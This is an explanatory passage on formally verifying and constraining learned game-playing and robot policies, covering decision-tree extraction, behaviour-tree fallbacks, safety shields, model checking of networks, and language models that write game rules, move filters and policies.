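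Delfosse and colleagues simulated a less reliable detector by hiding 5% of the objects and shifting the positions of the others by a few pixels. The players' scores got noticeably worse in only one of the nine games, *Kangaroo*. But networks chose the actions from the objects and relations in this test, so the results don't show how well the extracted trees would play with the same detection errors.

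An accurate list of objects may still leave out something the player needs. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the maze walls are part of the background and aren't on the list, so a program can't plan a route around them. If the list for *Seaquest* leaves out the oxygen gauge, the program can't include a rule to surface when oxygen is low. Whoever writes the list therefore limits both what the program can do and what a reader can learn about it.

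INTERPRETER had trouble with *Tennis* for a different reason. The player changes sides during the game, and no program of up to 64 nodes matched the network. The researchers extracted a 32-node program for each side and wrote a line of code to pick between them, which worked better than a single 64-node program. Splitting a task this way takes someone who understands the game, and it is less clear how to split walking into parts.

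### What a proof about the tree covers

If a team extracts a decision tree from a network, proves that the tree is safe and then runs the network, the proof doesn't apply to the network. The two may agree on nearly every choice, but one different choice can cause a crash. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, measured how much the tree and the network can differ.

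*MAVIPER* extended VIPER to several players in 2022. Researchers later trained networks to control five simulated drones that search a 20 × 20 grid for three targets and send each other short messages. They then extracted a decision tree for each drone, with about 1,800 tests in each tree. On 20,000 situations held back for testing, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time.

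The researchers translated the trees into a form that a model checker could analyse. The checker calculated probabilities for 18 requirements, and the trees met 16, including all five for safety. The probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. The trees did not meet the requirement for at least a 50% chance of finding all three targets within 200 steps, or another requirement about dividing up the work.

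Farooq and Iqbal also worked out what these results guarantee about the networks. Let ε be the share of choices on which tree and network disagree, and H the number of steps in a run. If the two never disagree during a run, they get the same result. The chance that they disagree at least once is at most H × ε, so

collision probability for the networks ≤ collision probability for the trees + H × ε

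With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the last term is 4.2. No probability can exceed 1, so the formula guarantees nothing here. It would guarantee that the networks stay below the 1% limit only if the trees disagreed with them on at most about one choice in 29,000.

The researchers therefore tested the networks directly in 10,000 simulated runs. The networks collided in 0.2% of them, and their other safety results were within 0.6 percentage points of those for the trees. Only 7% of the disagreements occurred when another drone was close enough to make a collision likely, which helps explain why the results were so similar. These tests are reassuring, but they don't prove that the networks are safe, and they apply only to starting positions like those in the simulation. The calculation for the trees was also partly an estimate, because the researchers modelled the neighbouring drones' behaviour from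 recorded runs.

For some networks, we can prove that the extracted program always makes the same choice as the network. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) gives conditions for doing this when a network behaves almost like a machine with a fixed set of states. Suppose the right action always scores at least 0.30 higher than any other when the network is exactly in one of those states. If small deviations from the state can reduce this lead by at most 0.10, and rounding by at most 0.04, the right action still leads by at least 0.16. A proof about the extracted program's choices then applies to the network too. But someone has to establish that these limits hold for every valid input and for runs of any length.

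Researchers can also analyse the network itself, and *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) lists many methods for doing so. Another option is to have a language model write the program from the start. With an extracted tree, the simplest solution is to run the tree and discard the network. In simplified Pong, this did not hurt performance, since the repaired tree never misses. For the drones, it might lower the share of runs that find every target from about 48% to 44%. On Walker2d, a tree like Ringer and Tokic's would earn less than half the network's reward, and with up to 1,024 leaves it would still be too large for most people to follow.

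## What can be proved when learned parts sit inside hand-written structures?

If a tree extracted from a network plays too badly to replace it, designers can keep the network and limit what it controls. *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees* (Sprague and Ögren, 2018) proves that a behaviour tree can include a network of any quality and still keep a system out of danger and bring it to its goal. The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, because hand-written controllers take over whenever the system gets close to danger or the network runs out of time.

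### A network with a time limit

The tree has three parts, in order of priority:

```
Sequence
├── Fallback
│   ├── state safe?
│   └── emergency controller
├── Fallback
│   ├── time left for the network?
│   └── hand-written controller
└── network
```

While the state is safe and there is time left, both fallback nodes return Success and the network acts. Near danger, the emergency controller acts and returns Running, so the tick goes no further. Once the time has run out, the hand-written controller acts instead of the network. The guarantee requires four conditions:

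1. From anywhere in a buffer zone around the dangerous states, the emergency controller avoids those states and brings the system back out of the zone.
2. No other controller can move the system far enough in one step to jump across the zone.
3. From wherever the emergency controller stops, the hand-written controller reaches the goal within a known time, without entering the zone on the way.
4. The network gets only a fixed amount of time, τ.

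The system then never enters a dangerous state, and the maximum time to reach the goal grows by at most τ. The third condition is the hardest to meet, because two controllers that work well separately can keep undoing each other's progress forever. Sprague and Ögren therefore also prove a version with two boundaries. The emergency controller takes over at the outer boundary and keeps control until the system is well inside the inner one.

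Their example is a cart with a pole hanging from it. The controller has to swing the pole upright by pushing the cart left and right, without moving it too far. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 50 neurons on about 355,000 examples of the best push.

| Controller | Seconds to balance | Total push (N·s) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated optimum | 10.249 | 3.696 |
| Network alone | 10.253 | 3.734 |
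| Hand-written controller alone | 20.161 | 8.402 |
| Behaviour tree with both | 14.785 | 4.479 |

The tree takes 44% longer than the network alone but is still much faster than the hand-written controller. Part of the delay comes from switching to the hand-written controller when the pole is almost upright, because the network performs poorly there.

The proof relies on a bound on how far the hand-written controller can move the cart from the centre. This bound is at least 31 pole lengths, no matter how weak the motor is. But in one of the simulations, the emergency controller takes over at a distance of 4. The hand-written controller might then keep triggering it, so the proof doesn't seem to guarantee that the pole ends up balanced in that simulation.

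A more serious limitation is that someone must already have a hand-written controller that always succeeds. Engineers had one for the pole, but nobody has one for winning at Go. The network can make the system faster or its movements more natural, but it can't extend the guarantee to a task that people don't know how to program. The guarantee may still be enough for a video game. Sprague and Ögren mention stories that can't move on to the next scene until a character has done something. A studio could let a network walk the character to a door and have ordinary path-following code take over if the character hasn't arrived after ten seconds.

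### Learned movement in ARC Raiders

The robot enemies in Embark Studios' online shooter *ARC Raiders* also combine learned locomotion with behaviour trees, each in a separate layer, according to 80 Level's *Inside the Magic of Machine Learning That Powers Enemy AI*.

Embark's machine-learning research lead, Singh-Blom (2026), writes in *Learning to Move*, a conference talk announcement, that the team taught the robots to "walk, run, stumble, and fight with intent" without hand-tuned logic, which could mean that the robots also learned their tactics. But design director Virgil Watkins told PCGamesN that the studio uses reinforcement learning for the locomotion of its larger, many-legged drones. His narrower description is more convincing because it agrees with 80 Level's, and because a talk announcement is partly an advertisement.

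Even the movement isn't entirely learned. Unreal Engine, whose software the studio uses, lists procedural animation (movement computed by written rules) alongside the physics system and the learned locomotion. *Arc Raiders’ enemies quietly cheat physics with an under-the-hood “magic” aid*, a second-hand report of Singh-Blom's talk, describes a hand-coded turning force the team calls "magic". It helps wounded robots keep chasing players when ordinary physics would leave them stuck.

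In a design like this, a programmer who wants robots to give up a chase sooner can edit the tree without retraining the legs. The network can't start a fight because its outputs don't include that action. But it can still take robots to places the developers didn't anticipate, which 80 Level reports happens occasionally. None of these accounts describes a formal proof. EA's goalkeeper has a similar division, with a network for positioning inside a larger hand-coded system.

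### How a shield finds the safe actions

A shield blocks individual actions instead of taking over whole stretches of behaviour. Programmers can write a shield by hand, as with the rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute one from a model of the environment and a rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. Such a rule can cover several steps, and *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of never choosing a certain action three times in a row.

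One of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds. In the formula for closing it, G means "always" and X means "one second later":

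G((open and X closed) → (XX closed and XXX closed))

The computation treats the task as a game between the controller and the environment:

1. List every state of the game. Here a state records the water level, the valve's setting and how recently it changed, which gives 602 states.
2. Cross out the states that break the rule.
3. Cross out any state where every action could lead to a crossed-out state, if the environment does the worst thing the model allows.
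4. Repeat step 3 until nothing changes. The states that remain form the safe set W.
5. In each state, allow only the actions whose every possible result is in W.

This works backwards from bad outcomes, as an endgame table works backwards from checkmates. For the tank, the shield stops the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, so opening at 93 brings the level to 99 at most, but opening at 94 could fill the tank. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it at 3 could empty the tank before the valve is allowed to open again. It blocks no other actions, because it rules out an action only if the environment could then force a violation whatever the controller did afterwards.

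A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. Replacement also works with a policy trained without a shield. But a learner whose mistakes are always replaced may never stop making them, particularly if training credits the unsafe choice with the reward the safe one earned. Punishing the unsafe choice doesn't guarantee that the learner will stop making it either, so designers have to leave the shield on after training.

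Alshiekh and colleagues tested a shield on a robot in a 9 × 9 grid that had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Computing the shield took two seconds. Only the unshielded learners had episodes with negative total reward, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. In a driving simulation, the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, but could not surface without divers while it still had enough oxygen. The shielded learner never broke these rules and performed about as well as the unshielded one.

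### Pac-Man and acceptable risk

An absolute rule is little use in Pac-Man if the ghosts move partly at random, because almost any move carries some chance of being caught. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore built a shield that compares risks. For each move a, a model checker computes p(a), the chance of being caught within the next ten steps if Pac-Man makes that move and then plays as safely as possible. The shield allows the move if

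δ × p(a) ≤ the lowest p of any available move

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. Suppose the risk is 2% for going left, 3% for going up and 10% for going right. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows any move with a risk of up to 4%, so it blocks only the move to the right. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest move, and with δ = 0 it allows everything.

The shield doesn't need to know which dots Pac-Man has eaten, since they don't affect the danger. Leaving them out reduces the model for one maze from about 10^50 states to 10^12. Jansen and colleagues then computed each state's shield separately, one ghost at a time, and ignored ghosts too far away to matter. The largest maze took about five and a half hours on a single processor core. These are the results over 300 training games:

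| Maze | Ghosts | Average score, no shield | Average score, shield | Games won, no shield | Games won, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% |

With four ghosts, Pac-Man scored much more but never won. The ghosts could take more than ten steps to surround it, and by the time the shield's calculation included the danger, it was too late to escape. The learner was also very simple, with three hand-picked inputs, so these results are weak evidence of how much a shield would help a strong player.

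Because p(a) assumes safe play afterwards, it understates the risk for a learner that keeps choosing the riskier allowed moves. Jansen and colleagues acknowledged that a series of such choices could break the safety requirement with high probability. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) give an example in which this kind of shield allows two actions that together exceed its 10% limit. They conclude that such shields guarantee no level of safety.

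They also proved that no shield can both guarantee a limit on the probability of failure and leave every safe policy alone. Suppose a robot is sent into one of two rooms with equal probability, each room has a shortcut that always destroys the robot, and the limit is 50%. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in whichever room the robot enters is certain to destroy the robot. When the robot is about to take the left shortcut, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the right room. If the shield allows both shortcuts, it isn't safe, and if it blocks either one, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit.

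Heck and colleagues therefore developed shields that keep the guarantee by giving the agent less freedom. One is built for the worst case of everything it can't observe, and in their tests it allowed only what an absolute rule would have allowed. Another starts from a record of past situations and adds permissions one by one while the total risk stays under the limit. It allowed much more but can require a very large record.

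### The drone that stopped

A shield's guarantee holds for any network, even after retraining, but it covers only things that must never happen, so a robot that stands still forever breaks no such rule. Without a reliable controller to fall back on, designers who want proof that a learned player reaches its goal have to check the specific network in its environment, and check again after every retraining.

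BehaVerify, a tool by Serbinowska and colleagues, translates a behaviour tree, its environment and a list of requirements into input for the model checker nuXmv. The model checker either confirms that a requirement holds in every reachable state or returns a counterexample, a run that breaks the requirement.

In their experiment, a drone flies to one goal after another on a 10 × 10 grid with 22 obstacles. A neural network replaces the usual path search. It takes in four whole numbers that give the positions of the drone and the goal, and outputs one of four directions or "no move". The researchers trained two such networks, each with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. One chose the correct move on all its training examples, and the other did so on 99.95%.

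Four inputs with ten values each have 10,000 combinations. BehaVerify ran each network on all of them and stored the answers in a table, which took the network's place in the model. The results are therefore exact for these two networks. The researchers checked two requirements:

- the drone is never on an obstacle;
- from every reachable state, the drone eventually reaches its current goal, unless the goal is itself on an obstacle.

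Both networks met the first requirement, and each check took less than a second. Only the network with perfect training accuracy met the second, which took 9 seconds to check. For the other network, whose training accuracy was 99.95%, nuXmv took 33 seconds to find a run in which the drone stops and never reaches its goal. That accuracy would mean only about five wrong answers even if the training examples covered all 10,000 inputs.

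The researchers could check obstacle avoidance one input at a time, because it depends only on whether the chosen move leads into an obstacle. Reaching the goal also depends on the moves that follow. A single "no move" is harmless, but it leaves the drone's position and goal unchanged, so the network receives the same four numbers on the next tick and gives the same answer again. A check of the network alone could catch this fault by forbidding "no move" away from the goal. It would still miss a drone that flies east from one square and west from the next, because both moves are legal and avoid every obstacle. To find that fault, the check has to follow the closed loop, in which each move determines the next input.

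The model checker uses the table instead of the network's weights, so the number of inputs matters far more than the size of the network. The table needs a row for each combination of input values. An n × n grid has n² possible positions and n² possible goals, so its table needs n⁴ rows, which is 160,000 for a 20 × 20 grid and 100 million for a 100 × 100 grid. EA's goalkeeper network takes 110 inputs. Even if each had only two possible values, the table would need about 10^33 rows.

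### A battery fault in a hand-written tree

BehaVerify also found a fault in a tree with no learned parts. Serbinowska and colleagues recreated a drone controller that other researchers had published as an example for a different checking tool, and added a requirement its designers had not checked: the drone must start landing whenever its battery is critical.

The tree breaks this requirement because some of its nodes have memory. The warehouse guard's tree starts from the top on every tick, but a sequence node with memory resumes the child that was running and skips those before it. If the battery becomes critical while the drone is performing its low-battery manoeuvre, the tree resumes the manoeuvre and skips the battery checks, so the drone doesn't land.

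The recreated tree isn't identical to the original, because the two tools treat some nodes differently, but Serbinowska and colleagues attribute the fault to the tree's design. The original tool could also express the battery requirement, but it timed out after five minutes on a simpler check of the drone's height. BehaVerify finished that check in 87 seconds, and in half a second after the researchers rewrote the tree to rely less on memory. The rewrite also cut the reachable states from about 7.5 million to about 95,000.

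BehaVerify is fast largely because it treats a whole tick as one step. On an artificial tree with 263 nodes, one check took 0.11 seconds, compared with 53 seconds when every visit to a node counted as a step. The slower method failed to finish within five minutes on a tree with 519 nodes, while the faster one took 2.2 seconds on a tree with 2,055. Fast checks make it practical to test more requirements, and the researchers credit this for the discovery of the battery fault.

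### Splitting a network into cases

When a network has too many inputs for a table, a verifier can work with its weights. Most of the networks in this section consist of neurons that compute a weighted sum z of their inputs and output

relu(z) = max(0, z)

This is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A verifier replaces each ReLU with two cases. Either z is at most 0 and the output is 0, or z is at least 0 and the output is z. Once a case is chosen for every ReLU, the whole network is a linear formula, which a solver can handle much as Z3 handled the extracted Pong tree.

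Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, describes a pair of neurons that works as a small example. To test whether a taxi has at least 4 units of fuel, it computes

relu(fuel − 3) − relu(fuel − 4)

Suppose a verifier has to prove that this never exceeds 1, even if the fuel level can be a fraction. Two neurons have four combinations of cases:

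| First neuron | Second neuron | Fuel | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 3 or less | 0 |
| on | off | 3 to 4 | fuel − 3 |
| on | on | 4 or more | 1 |
| off | on | impossible | none |

The output is at most 1 in every possible case, so three short checks cover infinitely many fuel levels. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, which is about 10^301 for the drone's 1,000 hidden neurons. Verifiers reduce this number by working out the range of values that each z can take. If the range is entirely negative or entirely positive, that neuron needs only one case. The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of neurons still undecided, whereas for a table it depends on the number of inputs.

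BehaVerify can translate a network's layers in this way when the inputs are too numerous or are not whole numbers, but Serbinowska and colleagues used tables in their reported experiments. A verifier that checks only the network, like any other check of single answers, would not detect a drone flying back and forth.

### A policy and its environment as one Markov chain

Chance affects many games, so designers may need the probability that a policy succeeds. They can describe such a game as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible next states and their probabilities for every state and action. Once a policy has fixed the action in each state, only the probabilities remain, and the result is called a Markov chain. If x(s) is the chance of reaching the goal from state s, then

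x(s) = the sum, over all next states s′, of P(s′) × x(s′)

where P(s′) is the probability of moving to s′ after the policy's action in s. The value of x is 1 at the goal and 0 wherever the goal is out of reach. Suppose a robot's chosen action leads to the goal with probability 0.6, into a hole with probability 0.1, and back to the same square with probability 0.3. Then x = 0.6 + 0.3x, so x is about 0.86. A simulation could only estimate this number.

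Gross used the tool COOL-MC, which starts at the first state, runs the network there, adds the states that the chosen action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. The model checker Storm then solves the equations. Language models had written these networks' weights directly, without training, but the check works the same way for a trained network.

| Task | States | Network's hidden layers | Best possible probability |
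|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a slippery frozen lake | 17 | 1 of 16 neurons | 0.822 |
| Complete two taxi jobs | 8,560 | 2 of 32 neurons | 1 |
| Complete two taxi jobs with a fuel reserve | 6,880 | 2 of 32 neurons | 1 |
| Complete three taxi jobs | 16,496 | 2 of 32 neurons | 1 |
| Turn a capital of 5 into 50 | 14,551 | 2 of 32 neurons | 1 |

The fuel-reserve rule requires the taxi to complete both jobs and, until then, never to have fewer than 4 units of fuel while carrying a passenger. One network chose a best action in only 37.9% of the states but met this requirement with probability 1. A language model then edited the weights to correct the wrong choices, which raised that share to 98.4%, but the edited network met the requirement with probability 0. As with the extracted trees, the number of wrong choices mattered less than whether they came up on the taxi's route. After Storm reported the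 failure, the language model repaired the network in one more round.

These models are far smaller than the games in earlier sections. Even the four-piece chess endings that researchers used to test Leela contain over a thousand times as many positions as the largest taxi task has states.

### What the proofs take for granted

Each of these proofs is about a model of the environment, and may not hold if the model is wrong. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the game counts as won as soon as the environment does something the model rules out. From then on the shield blocks nothing, so it offers no protection in conditions the model did not anticipate. Jansen and colleagues had to estimate the ghosts' behavior by watching them in small mazes, and looked only ten steps ahead partly because errors in that estimate build up over time. BehaVerify's drone moves exactly one square per tick,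 so its proof does not cover a drone in a strong wind.

Someone also has to write the right requirement. Gross took six networks that complete two taxi jobs with probability 1 and checked them on three jobs. Four completed the third job with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The original requirement was satisfied once the second job was done, so it placed no limits on what the taxi did next. A small change in wording can reverse a result. Serbinowska and colleagues describe a drone that picks directions arbitrarily. It can always still reach its goal, but it is false that it always will, because it might go north and south for ever. A designer who confused the two requirements could prove the first and think the drone was certain to reach its goal.

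The proofs also assume that the system has correct information about its state. In *Seaquest*, the learner received only the screen image, but the shield got the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of divers from the emulator's memory. The drone's network received exact coordinates. If its position came from a camera and was off by a square, the network would choose a move that was safe from the wrong square and might send the drone into an obstacle. To rule this out, engineers would have to prove that the network interpreting the camera's images does so correctly, and nobody has a formula that defines which images show an obstacle ahead.

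## What is regained when language models write the player's code?

The proofs in the previous section needed hand-written controllers or models of the environment. Language models can now write such programs, as well as whole players. The result is ordinary code that people can read, rerun and edit, although no person wrote it.

If a language model picks every move in a game, the choice still happens inside a network, and the model may not follow the rules. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla et al., 2026) reports that illegal moves caused 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, in a chess competition on the platform Kaggle.

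The alternative is to have the model write code before play begins. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey, separate language models that predict what an action will do from those that write a program to work it out. For games, researchers have tried three arrangements:

| What the language model writes | What chooses the moves |
|---|---|
| The rules of the game | An ordinary search that runs on those rules |
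| A filter for illegal moves | A language model, which tries again after a rejection |
| The whole policy | The written program |

### Rules for a search to play on

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in English and records of five games played with random moves. The model wrote a Python program, which they call a code world model, that lists the legal moves in a position, computes the position after a move, and determines whether the game is over and who has won. Monte Carlo tree search then uses this program to run 1,000 simulations per move, and the language model takes no part in choosing moves.

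First drafts often contain mistakes, so the researchers correct them in a refinement loop:

1. Turn every recorded move into tests. If X takes the centre of an empty tic-tac-toe board, the program must return a board with X in the centre and list eight legal moves for O.
2. Run the tests on the current program.
3. Send the language model a failed test with its error message, and ask for a corrected program.
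4. Keep every version, and choose which to revise next by a rule that favours versions that pass many tests or have had few revisions.
5. Stop when a version passes every test, or when the budget of calls to the model runs out.

The researchers tried this on ten games, including four they invented so that the model could not have seen them before. For the five games without hidden information, the loop produced correct programs. A search using these programs played about as well as the same search using the real rules, and it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro when Gemini chose its own moves. The method matched or beat Gemini in nine of the ten games.

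Hidden cards make the task harder, because the program must also infer what the opponent may hold. The program for gin rummy still failed about a fifth of its tests on the rules after 500 calls to the language model. Lehrach and colleagues suspect that the game's multi-stage scoring is the cause. Two other programs, for a bargaining game and an invented card game, passed every test but got nearly 2% of new moves wrong.

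A language model can also write an evaluation function for the search, as Shannon did by hand. No recorded game contains the correct score for a position, so the researchers could not test these functions in the same way. They had the model write several and picked the one that played best in a tournament.

The search on a code world model leaves the same kinds of records as any other Monte Carlo tree search. A person can also compare the model's code with the rulebook line by line.

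### A filter for illegal moves

If a language model chooses the moves, there is no need to write out all the rules. In AutoHarness, Gemini 2.5 Flash writes a function that checks whether a move is legal on a given board. During play the model proposes a move, and if the function rejects it, the model gets a warning and tries again. The function works like a shield, but it enforces only the rules of the game.

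To develop the filter, Lou and colleagues also have the model write a function that proposes moves. They run the code in ten copies of the game for up to 1,000 steps, stop at the first illegal move or crash, and send up to five failures back to the model. The model revises both functions if the filter accepted an illegal move, but only the proposing function if the filter correctly rejected it. The researchers removed lists of legal moves from the game's text so that the code could not copy them. Training took 14.5 rounds on average, though chess took 64.

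In new test runs, every move was legal in all 145 games. With its filter, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro across 16 two-player games and lost 38.2%.

The filters did worse in actual play than in testing. In 7 of 16 one-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash still made illegal moves with the filter on. The worst case was a sliding-tile puzzle, where 96.6% of its moves were legal, up from 84.7% without the filter. This is probably because the test moves came from the written code, while the moves in play came from the language model, which may make mistakes the code never made.

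### Whole policies

Lou and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash write complete policies for the 16 one-player games. The refinement loop scored each version 0 if it made an illegal move and 0.5 + 0.5r otherwise, where r is the game's reward from 0 to 1. A legal policy that earned no reward therefore scored 0.5, and the loop could improve it from there. The loop took 89.4 rounds on average.

The finished policies averaged 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2-High, a much larger OpenAI model that chose each move itself. The lead comes from three games:

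| Game | Written policy | GPT-5.2-High |
|---|---|---|
| Peg Jump | 1.000 | 0.429 |
| Fifteen Puzzle | 0.597 | 0.183 |
| 2048 | 0.912 | 0.745 |
| Bandit | 0.459 | 1.000 |
| Average of all 16 games | 0.870 | 0.844 |

GPT-5.2-High did better than the written policies in five games and tied with them in eight. The written policies cost almost nothing to run, while the tests of GPT-5.2 at two settings cost about $640. Lou and colleagues did not try written policies in two-player games, where a policy often needs to search through the opponent's replies.

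*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to Atari games. The language model received the positions, sizes and velocities of the objects on the screen, but no rules or demonstration. It wrote a policy and revised it using a record of each game and its score, for up to 20 games.

In Pong, one early version moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and kept arriving late. The next version aimed at where the ball would be five steps later. Slightly simplified, the change was:

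```
before:  target = ball.y
after:   target = ball.y + 5 * ball.dy
```

If the ball is at height 100 and moves 3 pixels per step, the new target is 115. The model also made the paddle stop moving at a distance of 4 pixels instead of 8. In the next game the score rose from −8 to +18, out of a possible 21. Anyone who has played Pong can see why the edit helped. The program also followed the ball, whereas the programs that researchers had extracted from trained networks followed the enemy's paddle.

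The +18 score comes from the best game of a run, so it probably overstates the program's average performance. A network trained for 20 million steps still did better at Pong, though the written program needed only about 25,000 steps. Revisions were also unreliable. In 72% of the 360 Atari games, the current program scored below the best one so far, so the researchers had to save the best version separately.

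Readable code can still earn reward for the wrong behaviour. For simulated robots, the language model defined named quantities such as body posture, and a random search fitted the weights that turn them into motor commands. The controller for the walking robot Walker2d scored about 1,389 but moved only 3.12 metres in 1,000 time steps, because it was rewarded for staying upright.

The feedback a model gets on its last attempt also matters. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write one policy for ten players who share an orchard and a river. Apples grow only if some players clean the river, and cleaning costs points. Too few cleaners and too many can produce the same average score, so the model can't tell from the score alone whether the program should assign more cleaners or fewer. When the feedback also included measures of equality and of how long the apples lasted,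 Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs earned 54% more. Gallego could see the difference in the code, which now adjusted the number of cleaners to the pollution instead of keeping it constant.

### One missing rule

All three arrangements accept a program because it did well in a sample of games. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows how a program can pass every sampled check and still be wrong where it matters.

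The experiment used a small chess-like game on a 5 × 5 board, normally declared a draw if it is unfinished after 100 moves. Aguilar Martín added a rule that the player with more pieces left at that point wins. Random players usually lose their general long before move 100, so the rule decided only 2.5% of their games, but it decided about half of the games between competent search algorithms.

A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, then wrote the game's code from a description that left out the new rule. If none of the roughly 40 random games in the check ended under that rule, the program could match all of them. It was also right about more than 98% of the positions that a search using it visited.

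To measure the effect of the omission, Aguilar Martín wrote a stand-in by hand that lacked only this rule. A search using the stand-in played 2,400 games against the same search using the full rules and scored 0.404, counting a draw as half a win. When both searches used the full rules, the score was 0.495, so omitting the rule lowered the score by 0.091. The search using the stand-in treats move 100 as a draw even when it is a piece behind, so it does not avoid lines of play that end that way, while its opponent favors them.

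Programs that the language model actually wrote did even worse. Nine of the 20 passed the check, and they scored 0.345, perhaps because they had other small faults. When the description included the rule, all 20 programs passed and scored 0.471.

The risk depends on how rare the rule is and how many games the check uses. If a random game triggers the rule with probability r, it fails to do so with probability 1 − r, and N independent games all fail to do so with probability (1 − r)^N. Multiplying by the cost of not knowing the rule gives the expected loss:

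danger = play cost × (1 − r)^N

Here r is what Aguilar Martín calls the rule's rarity, though a smaller r means a rarer rule. Suppose the play cost is 0.1:

| Random games that trigger the rule | Chance that 40 games all miss it | Danger with 40 games | Danger with 400 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 2.5% | 36% | 0.036 | 0.000 |
| 0.5% | 82% | 0.082 | 0.013 |
| 0.1% | 96% | 0.096 | 0.067 |

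The check almost always catches a missing rule if the rule is common. If only one random game in a thousand triggers the rule, a tester would need about 4,600 games for a 99% chance of catching the omission.

The formula covers only rules that the sample misses. It also treats the play cost as fixed, although it depends on how often skilled players reach the situation. Aguilar Martín had to search for a suitable rule, because in Connect Four every rule change that mattered to a skilled player also came up often in random games. When the descriptions of small games were complete, no program passed the check and then went wrong in play. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín confirmed this by comparing a program with the real rules in all 5,478 reachable positions.

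### Why more examples did not help

Showing the language model games in which the missing rule applies did not produce a correct program. Aguilar Martín supplied 54 real examples, and the resulting programs still lacked the rule. With 120 examples from constructed positions, a larger model's program got almost everything wrong, including rules the model had previously written correctly.

In another experiment, the refinement loop drew new random games in every round. All 120 programs lacked the rule, even though the larger samples almost certainly included cases where it applied. Aguilar Martín then found that the set-up had cut the error messages short, so they rarely showed the model the correct result. After fixing this, Aguilar Martín ran 12 more attempts, and all failed. Nine of those programs passed about 99.9% of the tests and failed only where the missing rule applied.

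If the sample contains no example of a rule, it gives no learner a reason to prefer a program with the rule to one without it. Failures that occur even when the sample does contain examples are specific to the models, which seem to translate the description rather than work out rules from data. In one trial, Claude Sonnet considered the mismatched positions and concluded that its draw "already matched the specification". Most of the evidence comes from GPT-5.4 models, with a few trials of two others, and Aguilar Martín accepts that stronger models may do better.

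With the rule added to the description, the first draft was correct, and a search using it played as well as one using the real rules. But someone has to notice that a rule is missing, and the best check for this used positions from skilled play.

Checking a program against random games can miss an error that a single game between competent players exposes. In an invented game called Beacon, each player has a secret type and loses immediately after making a move that is unsafe for that type. If both players survive eight moves each, they guess each other's type, which their moves have revealed. Two random players both survive in only one game out of 65,536, so random games almost never reach the guess. Aguilar Martín wrote a program by hand that was correct except that it reversed the final guess. It passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, then lost all 1,200 games it played. When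 Aguilar Martín replaced one of the random games with a game between competent players, the check found four errors and rejected the program.

This check needs a trusted version of the game to supply the right answers. A studio may have one for a finished game, but not for a new game that exists only as a description. For such games, *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (Serapio, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tests general properties over 100 random games, for example that every unfinished position has a legal move. It also uses a strong language model to write roughly five test games from the rules, including unusual endings such as a draw at the move limit. Those test games could expose a rule that the program gets wrong, but they will probably miss any rule that the description omits.

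### A Connect Four player in small pieces

In *On Integrating Large Language Models and Scenario-Based Programming for Improving Software Reliability*, Berzack and Katz (2025) kept people more closely involved. They had language models write a player for Connect Four, in which two players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. Their method, scenario-based programming, builds a program from many small scenarios that run side by side. Each scenario can request events, wait for them or block them. At every step, the program carries out an event that some scenario requests and none blocks. For example, one scenario blocks discs in full columns, and another requests the disc that would stop the opponent from completing a line.

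The researchers described one scenario at a time in English and read the code the language model wrote for it. A model checker then searched for games the player would lose. In one, the opponent had three discs on a diagonal with both ends open, and the player could block only one end. The language model could not identify the problem, but it wrote a working defence after the researchers explained the problem. The researchers could turn such games into tests for later versions.

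Some scenarios conflicted. One might block a move that would help the opponent later, even when that move would win the game immediately. At the language model's suggestion, the researchers gave requests and blocks numerical priorities, so that a winning move could override most blocks. This fixed the problem but made the program slightly harder to read, because a block may no longer hold if a request in another scenario has a higher priority.

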